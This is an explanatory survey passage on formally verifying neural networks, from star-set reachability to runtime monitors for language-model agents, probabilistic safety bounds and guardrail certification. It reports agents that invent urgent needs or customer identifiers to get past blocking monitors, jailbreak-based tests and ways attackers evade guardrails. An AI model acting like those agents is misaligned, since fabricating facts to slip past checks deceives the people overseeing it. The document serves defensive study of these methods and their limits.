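NNV is an open-source MATLAB toolbox based on star sets. Its first version handled simple feed-forward and convolutional networks and control loops, and its second added recurrent networks and networks that label every pixel of an image. Later extensions began as separate prototypes with their own interfaces, and NNV3 combines them in one pipeline. A computation engine loads an ONNX or MATLAB model and passes a set through it layer by layer. An analyser then checks the result against a specification, which can be written in VNN-LIB, and searches for counterexamples. Automated tests run after every change to the code.

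To add a new kind of data, a developer defines what the centre and generators stand for and how each layer transforms them:

| Set type | What the generators describe |
|---|---|
| ModelStar | changes to the network's weights |
| VolumeStar | changes to a video or a three-dimensional scan |
| GraphStar | changes to the data attached to a graph's nodes and edges |

A network's weights can change after training because of hardware faults, or because engineers round them to save memory. Rounding to 8 bits leaves 256 possible values, so a weight moves by at most half a step, or about 0.2% of the layer's range. Tumlin and colleagues allowed changes of this size in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits. ModelStar proved that the answer stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, while a rival method, Certificated-Robust, proved it for 13. The answer may stay correct for the other images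 too, but neither method's bounds were tight enough to tell.

The comparison changed one layer at a time. Changing a wide layer, or several layers at once, adds so many generators that the analysis becomes much slower. ModelStar also does not model a chip's fixed-point arithmetic, so it closes only part of the implementation gap.

The other extensions work on small examples so far. VolumeStar proved robustness to changes of up to 3/255 per pixel for 7 of 10 four-frame videos of digits, taking about 36 seconds per video. The graph experiments used a model of a power grid with 24 nodes. For a small network trained on census data, NNV3 proved for 89% of the inputs that changing only the sensitive attribute would not change the prediction. When the other features could also vary by up to 0.1, the figure fell to 22%.

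NNV3 cannot yet handle attention layers. For networks too large for star sets, it offers a conformal method, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

### What the tools can prove about control loops

The ARCH workshop's yearly friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for systems with neural controllers. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results without ranking the tools. The table shows six of the tasks for three of them:

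| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Quadrotor altitude | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Airplane attitude | violated, 7 s | violated, 6 s | violated, 2 s |
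| Spacecraft docking | undecided | no result | undecided |

The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but the second was trained on sets of states instead of single points, which made CORA's proof about 180 times as fast. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control loops, had to divide the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 boxes.

The docking problem limits a spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. The motion looks stable in simulations, but CORA's reachable set grows rapidly over time. JuliaReach could prove the property only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. For another unsolved problem, a pole balanced on a cart, they suspect that the cause is the high frequency of the control steps. That controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times.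 If each step enlarged the set by 1% and nothing shrank it, the final set would be about 145 times too wide. CORA found a proof for starting ranges 40% as wide as the originals.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at intervals. On a pendulum problem it found a violation, while the other three tools proved that the property holds. Both results can be correct, because they concern different systems. An engineer who models the timing wrongly may therefore get a valid proof that does not apply to the actual controller.

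One of the problems involves a system, related to ACAS Xu, that advises pilots to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder, already descending, and must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically for ten seconds. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked only two simplified cases, in which the pilot always picks either the middle permitted acceleration or the worst one. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety in both cases for a descent of 19.5 feet per second, but only in the middle case for 22.5. At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, they found violations in both cases.

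At a descent rate of 28.5 feet per second, no advice from the network can prevent the violation. The rules permit an upward acceleration of at most a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². Even if the pilot applies it at once, the aircraft loses 2 × 28.5 − ½ × 10.7 × 2² ≈ 35.5 feet in two seconds. It starts at most 133 feet above the intruder, so the separation falls below 98 feet. As with the second ACAS Xu property, the counterexample points to a fault in the requirement.

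The 12 problems were the same as in 2025. The tools solved essentially the same ones as they did that year, although JuliaReach became much faster on several. None of the controllers has more than a thousand units.

### Steering between the tested conditions

A car that steers by camera is harder to analyse, because there is no simple equation for what the camera will see next. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, worked around this in the driving simulator CARLA. They rendered each point on a route twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two images:

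image(s) = clear + s · (disturbed − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The perturbation set now depends on a single number, the strength s, instead of thousands of independent pixels. CROWN can bound the steering for all strengths at once, including strengths at which nobody has driven. The researchers divided the range into 16 pieces to tighten the bounds.

They then worked out how much steering error the car can tolerate. The lane leaves 0.668 metres on each side of the car. At speed v and with wheelbase L, a constant steering error δ, in radians, moves the car sideways by v²T²δ/(2L) in T seconds. With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, the limit is about 0.84 degrees. The researchers took T from laps on a simulated highway and reused it for an urban arterial road. A network passes if the disturbance cannot push its steering error, averaged over a lap, beyond this limit.

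On the highway, the verifier's verdicts matched the simulated drives in all six combinations of network and disturbance. On the arterial road, a network trained in all conditions drove safely in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it for either. The verifier allows the disturbance's strength to change from one point to the next, and some of the resulting patterns, which are unlikely to occur in a real drive, push the average error about 20% over the limit.

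The researchers also looked for failures at intermediate strengths. For a network trained only in clear weather, the average error under low sun on the arterial was 0.37 times the limit at full strength but 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.60. The network would have passed a check at full strength alone. For fog, the error rose from 0.69 times the limit at full strength to 1.01 times at a strength of 0.41.

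However, this network also left its lane on every lap at full strength, even though the calculated error was within the limit. The criterion therefore missed failures that ordinary driving revealed, and nobody has yet checked the predictions for intermediate strengths by driving. Averaging lets errors to the left and right cancel, and the images come from fixed positions along the route, so the calculation does not follow the car as it drifts. The study gives a sound bound on average steering over a set of images, but it does not prove that the car stays in its lane.

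### Rules for the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that search files or book flights. No current method can compute its reachable set, because the model has billions of weights and many attention layers, and no equation describes the websites and people it deals with. But the agent affects the outside world through its tool calls, which other software can inspect. A formal rule therefore restricts the sequence of calls, known as a trace, without requiring any analysis of the model.

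Temporal logic can express such rules, with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and W ("weak until"). Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use the example of a company whose travel manual requires a distance check before any booking:

(not book) W check

This rule forbids bookings until a check happens, and if no check ever happens, bookings stay forbidden. It can also be written as an automaton, a machine with states and transitions. The automaton starts in the state "unchecked", where a check leads to "checked" and a booking leads to "violation". In "checked", bookings are allowed.

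An employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The agent then proposes five calls:

| Step | Proposed call | State | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | book a train | unchecked | block |
| 2 | book a flight | unchecked | block |
| 3 | check the distance (result: 700 km) | unchecked | allow, move to "checked" |
| 4 | book a business-class flight | checked | block |
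| 5 | book an economy flight | checked | allow |

The distance rule permits step 4, but a separate rule on the call's arguments allows business class only if the reason is urgent and no economy seat is available. MENTOR checks such conditions with an SMT solver, which can also supply a permitted value, here "economy". Each route has its own copy of the automaton, so a check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal.

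An agent that never books anything also satisfies the distance rule, so the manual needs a second rule, F booked ("eventually booked"). A monitor cannot enforce this rule as it does the distance rule. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) points out that no unfinished trace can violate an "eventually" rule, because the required event may still happen. MENTOR therefore treats "done" as a call and blocks it while a booking is outstanding. To avoid endless runs, it gives up after a set number of calls (25 in one benchmark), so a run can still end without a booking.

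Some checks can take place before the agent starts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes AgentProof, a tool that examines an agent's workflow as a graph. It can check up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 55% violated a policy on human approval. Such checks work only if the possible steps are known in advance. Most agents choose their next step after seeing the last result, so a monitor has to check each call as the agent makes it.

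Auditors can also apply the rules to recorded traces. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" on logs from AgentDojo, a security benchmark. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs overall and 79.2% of those on banking tasks. The logs contain no approvals, so the rules reacted to every payment or deletion, as a list of forbidden words would. On a second benchmark, three independent monitoring programs flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks, which suggests that the logic worked correctly and the logs lacked the necessary information.

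### What the checks cost and achieve

Evaluating a rule takes little time. In *VIGIL* (2026), a similar system for coding agents, the check took 0.27 seconds. Total overhead was 4.38 seconds per trace, 92.5% of which a language model spent translating instructions into rules. MENTOR translates each manual only once, and in one set of tasks it raised a small agent's time per call from 0.59 to 0.73 seconds. Progent, a guard that has a language model revise its rules during the task, took 31 seconds. Such measurements are still rare. Dantas and colleagues found that only one of six enforcement systems gave a usable overhead figure in milliseconds.

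It is less clear how much the checks improve the agent's work. Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs complied with the manual. MENTOR raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks, so the agent still failed most of the retail tasks. Elkoussy and Perez blocked each forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. Compliance improved for five of seven models and fell slightly for the other two, both strong models. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst option for four of the seven.

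Blocking can also fail more seriously. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a guard stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard blocked one approach, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers. This was a single experiment with two fairly small models, and the survey rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

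*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which fixed checks improved task success as well as safety, because the blocked action would have silently corrupted the data the agent needed. Telling the agent what it can do instead probably helps too. In the travel example, a guard that only blocked business class left some agents repeating the request until they ran out of calls, whereas MENTOR names a call that would be allowed.

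### Translating manuals into rules

A person or a language model still has to turn the manual into formulas. The survey by Dantas and colleagues cites a test in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. 96.1% of its translations were well-formed, but only 24.8% had the right meaning, and the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Newer models do better, but the choice of model still matters. One of MENTOR's agents completed 64% of a set of tasks correctly in all three runs when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, and 34% when the open-weight model Qwen3.8 wrote them.

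MENTOR tests its translations before using them. One model writes the formulas, and another generates example traces and labels each as compliant or not. A program then checks the traces against the formulas and returns any mismatch with the labels to the models. This catches many mistakes, but both models can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and Anand and colleagues do not claim that the result is correct.

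The monitor also needs facts from ordinary text, such as whether the employee gave an urgent reason. MENTOR uses a language model to extract them. Every later step is deterministic, but a wrong fact can still lead to a wrong decision. In one domain, an agent succeeded on 79% of tasks when GPT-4.1 extracted the facts and on 7% when the much smaller Gemma 4 did.

### What such rules cannot express

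Rules over actions can refer to the tools the agent called, their arguments, the order of the calls and their results. They cannot express that a sentence is true, polite or harmless, because no formula defines these properties. Kekatos and colleagues exclude judgements about the meaning of free text from their method, and MENTOR does not check what the agent writes to people.

When a rule cannot check whether a claim is true, it can sometimes check where the claim came from. In the travel experiments, unguarded agents often invented an urgent business need to get a business-class seat. MENTOR can require that the employee stated the need in the original request, but it cannot check whether the need is real, so an employee who lies still gets the seat.

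Elkoussy and Perez apply the same idea to answers about computer code. Their rule requires every file name, identifier and number in the answer to appear in the output of an earlier tool call. This catches names that the model made up or recalled from training. But if the agent has seen two functions and two files, it can assign each function to the wrong file and still satisfy the rule.

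## Guarantees for models too large to prove outright

No verifier described so far can handle a language model with billions of weights, but anyone with access to the model can run it many times and count the failures. Statistical methods can then use that count to put an upper bound on how often the model fails. The usefulness of the bound depends on how closely the tested inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, or those an attacker would pick.

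### How many trials a bound needs

The standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. It generalises the calculation from the first section, in which 100 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 3% with 95% confidence. If n trials produce no failure, the limit p satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.99%. Three failures in 300 trials raise it to about 2.6%, although the observed rate is 1%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which divides the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, so 300 trials without a failure give an upper limit of 1.2%.

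Limiting the failure rate to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or 35 days at one response per second. A single failure raises the required number of trials to about 4.7 million.

The calculation assumes that the tester chose the system before seeing the results. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes, and its certificate will look the same as a valid one.

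Attackers are a bigger problem because they choose their inputs. The three-unit network from the first section fails on only 0.1% of random inputs, but an attacker who knows where its spike is can make it fail every time.

### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing the random part is noise that the engineer adds, so nobody has to guess how inputs will be distributed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give this procedure for an image:

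1. Make 100 copies of the image and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Run the network on the copies and note the most common label.
2. Repeat this with a larger batch of fresh copies, typically 100,000, and count how often that label appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit p on the probability of the label under noise.
4. If p is above ½, return the label with the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

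Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. No change to the image smaller than R alters the answer of the smoothed classifier, which returns the most common label over all noisy copies. This guarantee does not apply to the original network.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the second batch has only 100 copies, all 100 get the same label, and the permitted error probability is 0.001. Then p is 0.001^(1/100), or about 0.933. Since Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.5, R is about 0.75. If the batch had 100,000 copies and all got the same label, p would be about 0.99993 and R about 1.9. A thousand times as many copies would therefore make the radius only about two and a half times as large.

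The proof considers what an attacker can achieve by moving the image a distance d, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the movement. The probability of the original label then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, this is Φ(0.5), or 0.69, for d = 0.5. At d = 0.75 it falls to exactly ½, where the predicted label can change. The argument does not depend on the network's structure, so it works for a network of any size.

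The distance is Euclidean, whereas most of the verifiers above use a box that limits how much each value can change. For a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 2/255, the farthest corner of the box is 0.43 from the image, so a radius of 0.75 covers the box. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the corner is 3.0 away, so the same radius does not cover the box.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They certified the correct label for 49% of the test images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3, which needed more noise. The extra noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

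*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a rival method with deterministic guarantees, makes two objections to smoothing. The first is that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. This is less serious than it sounds, because when all copies agree, doubling their number from 100 to 200 cuts the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million for the same radius. The second objection, that each image needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs, is more serious. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy and almost ten times the speed by calculating how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network.

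The guarantee covers every change within the radius, which is rare among methods based on sampling. But a sticker on a stop sign usually changes the image by much more than the radius. An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain instead of giving a wrong label. A carefully chosen change whose size is close to the radius can split the votes almost evenly, and the classifier then often declines to answer.

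### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a network's single answer with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual procedure. An engineer scores each of several labelled examples not used in training, for instance as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. With nine examples and a 90% target, the highest of the nine scores becomes the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below it.

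Say the threshold is 0.8, and a traffic-sign network gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.55 for "limit 30", 0.30 for "limit 80" and 0.15 for "stop". The scores are 0.45, 0.70 and 0.85, so the set contains the two speed limits.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine examples, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the ten places. The set misses the correct label only when that score is the highest, which happens one time in ten. With 500 examples, a more realistic number, the threshold is the 451st smallest score and the probability of including the correct label is between 90% and 90.2%. This holds however bad the network is, although a bad network produces sets too large to be useful. NNV3's probabilistic mode, mentioned in the previous section, uses the same kind of reasoning.

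The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as the joint probability of the examples staying the same when they are reordered. This is weaker than requiring independent draws from one distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable even though each card affects what can come next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) still calls it a strong assumption, because it excludes many changes over time or between environments that often occur in practice. A camera calibrated in summer, for example, has no guarantee in winter. An attacker who chooses a photograph after seeing the threshold also breaks the assumption.

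The 90% coverage is also an average over all inputs. If nine in ten photographs were taken in daylight, a system can reach 90% overall with 95% coverage by day and 45% by night. Angelopoulos and Bates describe variants that calibrate each group separately, which helps if the engineer knows which groups matter and has enough examples of each.

### Bounding the responses to one prompt

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree, and the probability of each response is the product of the probabilities along its branch. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) searches this tree to find how likely a response is to comply with a rule. A separate program, called an oracle, checks whether a finished response complies.

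Suppose the rule forbids revealing real email addresses. To keep the example short, whole phrases count as single tokens:

1. Before the search, the probability of compliance could be anything from 0 to 1.
2. One run of the model gives 0.60 to a refusal, which complies, 0.25 to "The address is", and 0.15 to all other openings. Compliance is now at least 0.60.
3. BEAVER always continues the most probable unfinished response, here "The address is". A real address follows with probability 0.2, so responses carrying 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 of the probability violate the rule. The remaining 0.20 of this branch is still unfinished.

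The search has found compliant responses with a total probability of 0.60 and responses that violate the rule with a total of 0.05. The remaining 0.35 is unexplored, so the probability of compliance is between 0.60 and 0.95. These bounds have no confidence level because the search adds up known probabilities instead of estimating them. As in branch and bound, the engineer can stop the search at any time and keep the bounds reached so far.

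Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if its compliance is certainly below 0.9 and safe if it is certainly at least 0.9. The prompt in the example can't yet be classified as either. If the search found more violating responses, with a further 0.06 in total probability, the upper limit would fall to 0.89 and the prompt would be risky.

The tests covered five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined an ordinary benchmark request with an adversarial instruction. The table gives the number of prompts found risky, safe and open.

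| Model | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The models' ranking depends on the task. Qwen3-4B has the fewest risky prompts for toxic text, but for insecure code its number is close to Gemma's. For code, between 40% and 54% of the prompts remained unresolved.

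Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws complete responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the different ones it has seen. That verifier's limits are also certain, but every draw requires generating a full response, and repeated responses don't tighten the limits. On toxic text, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the model runs. On code, it found only 1.2 times as many.

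Wadhwa and colleagues also applied the search to two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took reasoning in which the drafted code was secure, then bounded what the model would do next. The final answer was risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, which a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed.

The method needs the model's next-token probabilities, which companies usually do not reveal in full when they offer a model only through an online interface. Responses in these tests had at most 32 tokens, about two sentences, because the tree grows too fast for longer ones. The limits also hold only at temperature 1. Temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens, and a value of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

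### Very rare harmful responses

When a well-trained model receives a plain harmful request, violations may be too rare for random sampling to find. Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but first explore the branches they judge most likely to turn harmful. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless responses, and prefer branches whose activations point in the harmful direction. This preference is only a guess, but it cannot make the result wrong, because each harmful response found has a known probability and the sum of these probabilities is always a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful response.

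In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a response counted as harmful if it named any of three acids. Random sampling and the guided search each had a budget of 1,000 tokens. Random sampling found no harmful response and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. The guided search proved that the probability is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one response in 2.4 million.

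This result was at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, where the model nearly always picks the most probable tokens, the lower bound was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which has no practical meaning. A certificate for one setting is therefore little evidence about another, and whoever downloads the weights chooses the setting.

The method gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm, so it can show that a model is not perfectly safe but never that it is safe enough. The true probability in the experiment could be 4 × 10⁻⁷ or 1%. BEAVER gives both a lower and an upper bound. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of the guided search with an equal budget, it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did.

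### From one prompt to many

A result for one prompt does not cover rewordings of it. To cover more, Wadhwa and colleagues treat the 300 prompts for each task as random draws from a larger collection, in which every request is paired with 100 to 200 adversarial instructions. BEAVER classifies each sampled prompt, and the Clopper-Pearson interval then bounds the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the collection for leaked email addresses is risky for each of the five models. For insecure code the figure is at least 27% for every model, and for toxic text it ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to between 83% and 90% for the three weakest models.

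The adversarial instructions come from published collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The sample therefore doesn't resemble ordinary use or the work of an attacker who keeps trying until something succeeds. This matters little for these results, because a high failure rate on attacks that anyone can look up is a problem whatever else attackers might try. But a low failure rate would not show that a model is safe. Even if it were safe on 99% of the collection, an attacker could use the other 1% or write a new prompt.

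*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a programming language for describing such collections. It represents the possible ingredients of a prompt as a graph. A short program picks parts of the graph at random, turns them into text or images, runs the model and computes the interval. An auditor can then see exactly which distribution a certificate covers, and can change that distribution without rewriting the test.

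In one application the program picks a road scene, a driving simulator draws it, and a model that accepts images answers a question about it. With 200 samples per task and 95% confidence, two small models from 2023 and 2024 gave the correct answer this often:

| Task | Llava, clear | Llava, rain | Qwen2-VL, clear | Qwen2-VL, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | 89–96% | 50–62% | 78–88% | 3–10% |
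| Is it necessary to stop? | 19–30% | 58–71% | 49–61% | 79–90% |

Chaudhary and colleagues describe Qwen2-VL's result for right turns in rain as a critical safety failure. But the correct answer to that question was always "yes", so the model erred only by advising against turns that were possible. A model that always answered "no" would score zero on this task without causing a crash. The stopping task is more relevant to safety, and both models did better on it in rain than in clear weather. The intervals are sound, but they measure agreement with the specification, which in the first row is not a measure of danger.

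Chaudhary and colleagues also combined Lumos with BEAVER to test for leaked email addresses. When they drew one response per prompt, the models Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B kept the addresses private with a probability of 94% to 99%. When they used BEAVER to examine all possible responses to each prompt, this probability averaged between 39% and 90% for Llama and between 52% and 76% for Qwen, which means Qwen has at least a 24% chance of leaking an address on average.

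Both sets of figures can be right, because they describe different distributions. The single responses were generated with the models' default settings, which favour likely tokens, while BEAVER used the unmodified probabilities. The single-response figures are more relevant to people who use the model as supplied, and BEAVER's to those worried about attackers who have the weights.

### Certified generation

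The methods so far measure a finished model, whereas *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) changes how the model writes and then bounds the remaining risk. A second model, called a guardrail, scores the text for risk at the end of each claim (roughly a sentence). If the risk is too high, the system deletes the claim and writes another. If it gets stuck, it disturbs the model's stored intermediate results to get more varied text.

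To certify the result, Kang and colleagues run the system on a set of calibration prompts, average the risk scores and compute an upper limit on the true average. For example, with 300 prompts and an average score of 5%, one of their two formulas gives a limit of 8.7% with 95% confidence. To account for testing many versions, they divide the permitted error probability among all the settings they try. On two benchmarks of harmful requests, every certified setting stayed below the target of 10%. The system took about 7 seconds per response, compared with more than 40 for writing ten responses and choosing the safest.

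The inequalities in the proof of their main theorem concern the average risk across responses, although the theorem reads like a limit on the risk of each response. If nine responses in ten have a risk of 0 and the tenth has a risk of 1, the average is 0.1, and one user in ten gets a harmful answer.

As with any specification that relies on a judge, the certificate covers only what the guardrail scores as risk. The same guardrail also determines which claims the system rewrites, so harm it fails to detect is neither removed nor counted. The benchmark prompts included attack strings that an algorithm had optimised to make the language model comply. The algorithm did not target the guardrail, but a real attacker who knew about it would.

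### How often the guardrail is wrong

Because so much depends on the guardrail, it would be useful to bound its errors too. The simple way is to test it on labelled examples kept out of training, but labelled safety data are scarce. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, derive a bound from the training examples instead.

They start from an existing guardrail and adapt it to new guidelines with a change so small that a few bits can describe it. There are at most 2ᵏ different changes of k bits, and if k is small, it is unlikely that any of them fits thousands of examples by luck. In the simplest textbook version of the argument, with n examples and 95% confidence, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

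√((k · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

For an eight-billion-parameter guardrail, Lamb and colleagues reduced the description from 576 bits to 80 by using a single scale factor for all 32 layers instead of one per layer. With 10,000 examples, this reduces the margin in the formula from 14 percentage points to 5. Their own formula gives a tighter bound. In tests with five guardrails and four benchmarks, the 80-bit style of adaptation gave the best bound in all 40 comparisons.

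The bound holds only while the monitored model, its decoding settings, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same. The distribution may include attacks, but when a new kind of jailbreak spreads, the developer has to collect new examples and compute the bound again. The original guardrail must also be independent of the examples, which is hard to establish when they come from public benchmarks that may have been in its training data.

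### A proof about the last layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, try to prove that a guardrail flags harmful prompts. A whole transformer is too hard to bound, so they analyse only its final step. There the transformer has already turned the prompt into a list of numbers x, and the guardrail computes a weighted sum and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

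The specification requires every point inside a box in the space of these numbers to score above the threshold. Kezins and colleagues run 10,000 known harmful prompts through the transformer and draw the box around the resulting points, rotated to fit them closely. Because the score rises with z, only the corner where z is lowest needs checking. With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, a box with x₁ from 1 to 2 and x₂ from 0 to 1.5 has its lowest z at 2 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, giving a score of 0.62. If x₂ can reach 3, the lowest z is −1 and the score is 0.27, so the box fails a threshold of 0.5 even if no actual prompt lies near that corner.

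Kezins and colleagues tested three guardrails they had trained themselves, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every box failed, including smaller boxes around clusters of similar prompts. The largest box was bound to fail because some of the 10,000 prompts had themselves scored as low as 0.002, and running the guardrails on the prompts would have revealed those errors. Even a pass would have meant little for the Llama guardrail, because its box contained only 23% of the harmful prompts held back to test the specification.

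They also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same points, and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. The result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised the share to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT, but the GPT-2 guardrail then also flagged 83 of 100 harmless test prompts, and the BERT guardrail flagged 59. These percentages have no confidence level. They are correct if harmful prompts follow the fitted distributions, which nobody has shown.

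The analysis does not cover the transformer that produces the numbers, which is the part an attacker can influence. Rewording a harmful request changes x and may move it far from the 10,000 known points, where neither the boxes nor the fitted distributions specify what the guardrail should do.

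## Testing robustness by searching for failures

Random sampling shows how often a model fails, but an attacker needs only one input that makes it fail. Testers therefore search for such inputs as an attacker would, using the result of each attempt to choose the next. Finding no failures doesn't prove that the model is robust, and how strongly it suggests robustness depends on how well the tester searched.

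### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on neural networks reuse the mathematics of training. Training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step:

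next x = clip(x + α · sign(∇L(x)))

The gradient ∇L(x) lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. PGD uses only the signs of these rates, so every pixel moves up or down by the same step size α. If a pixel is then more than ε from its original value, the clip function moves it back to the edge of the perturbation set.

Take an image of two pixels, a and b, both 0.5, and a network whose margin for the correct label is 2a − 3b + 0.9. The loss rises as the margin falls, so each step lowers a and raises b. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04:

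| Step | a | b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.0 |
| 3 (clipped from 0.38 and 0.62) | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.1 |

After the third step the network gives the wrong label. One large step would have been enough here because the margin is a linear function. In a real network the gradient changes from point to point, so testers use tens or hundreds of steps and often restart from random points in case the search gets stuck.

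Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), this figure is particularly sensitive to the attack's settings. Two papers that report "accuracy under PGD" may therefore describe very different tests.

### Toolkits and leaderboards

A tester can write PGD in about ten lines of code, but also needs other attacks, a way to run them on different kinds of model, and settings that others can repeat. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library, wraps models from frameworks such as PyTorch and scikit-learn in a common interface, so the same attack code works on all of them. It covers four threats: evasion (altered inputs), poisoning (corrupted training data), extraction (copying a model) and inference (learning about a model's training data).

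ART is still popular but no longer changes much. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counts 27,716 downloads in 30 days, including automated ones, but the latest version in June 2026 was 1.20.1, released in July 2025. In May 2026, NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) recorded that a component of ART for automated pipelines can run malicious code hidden in a model file when it loads the file for testing. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists this and two similar flaws, all rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An auditor who tests other people's models should therefore run that component on an isolated machine.

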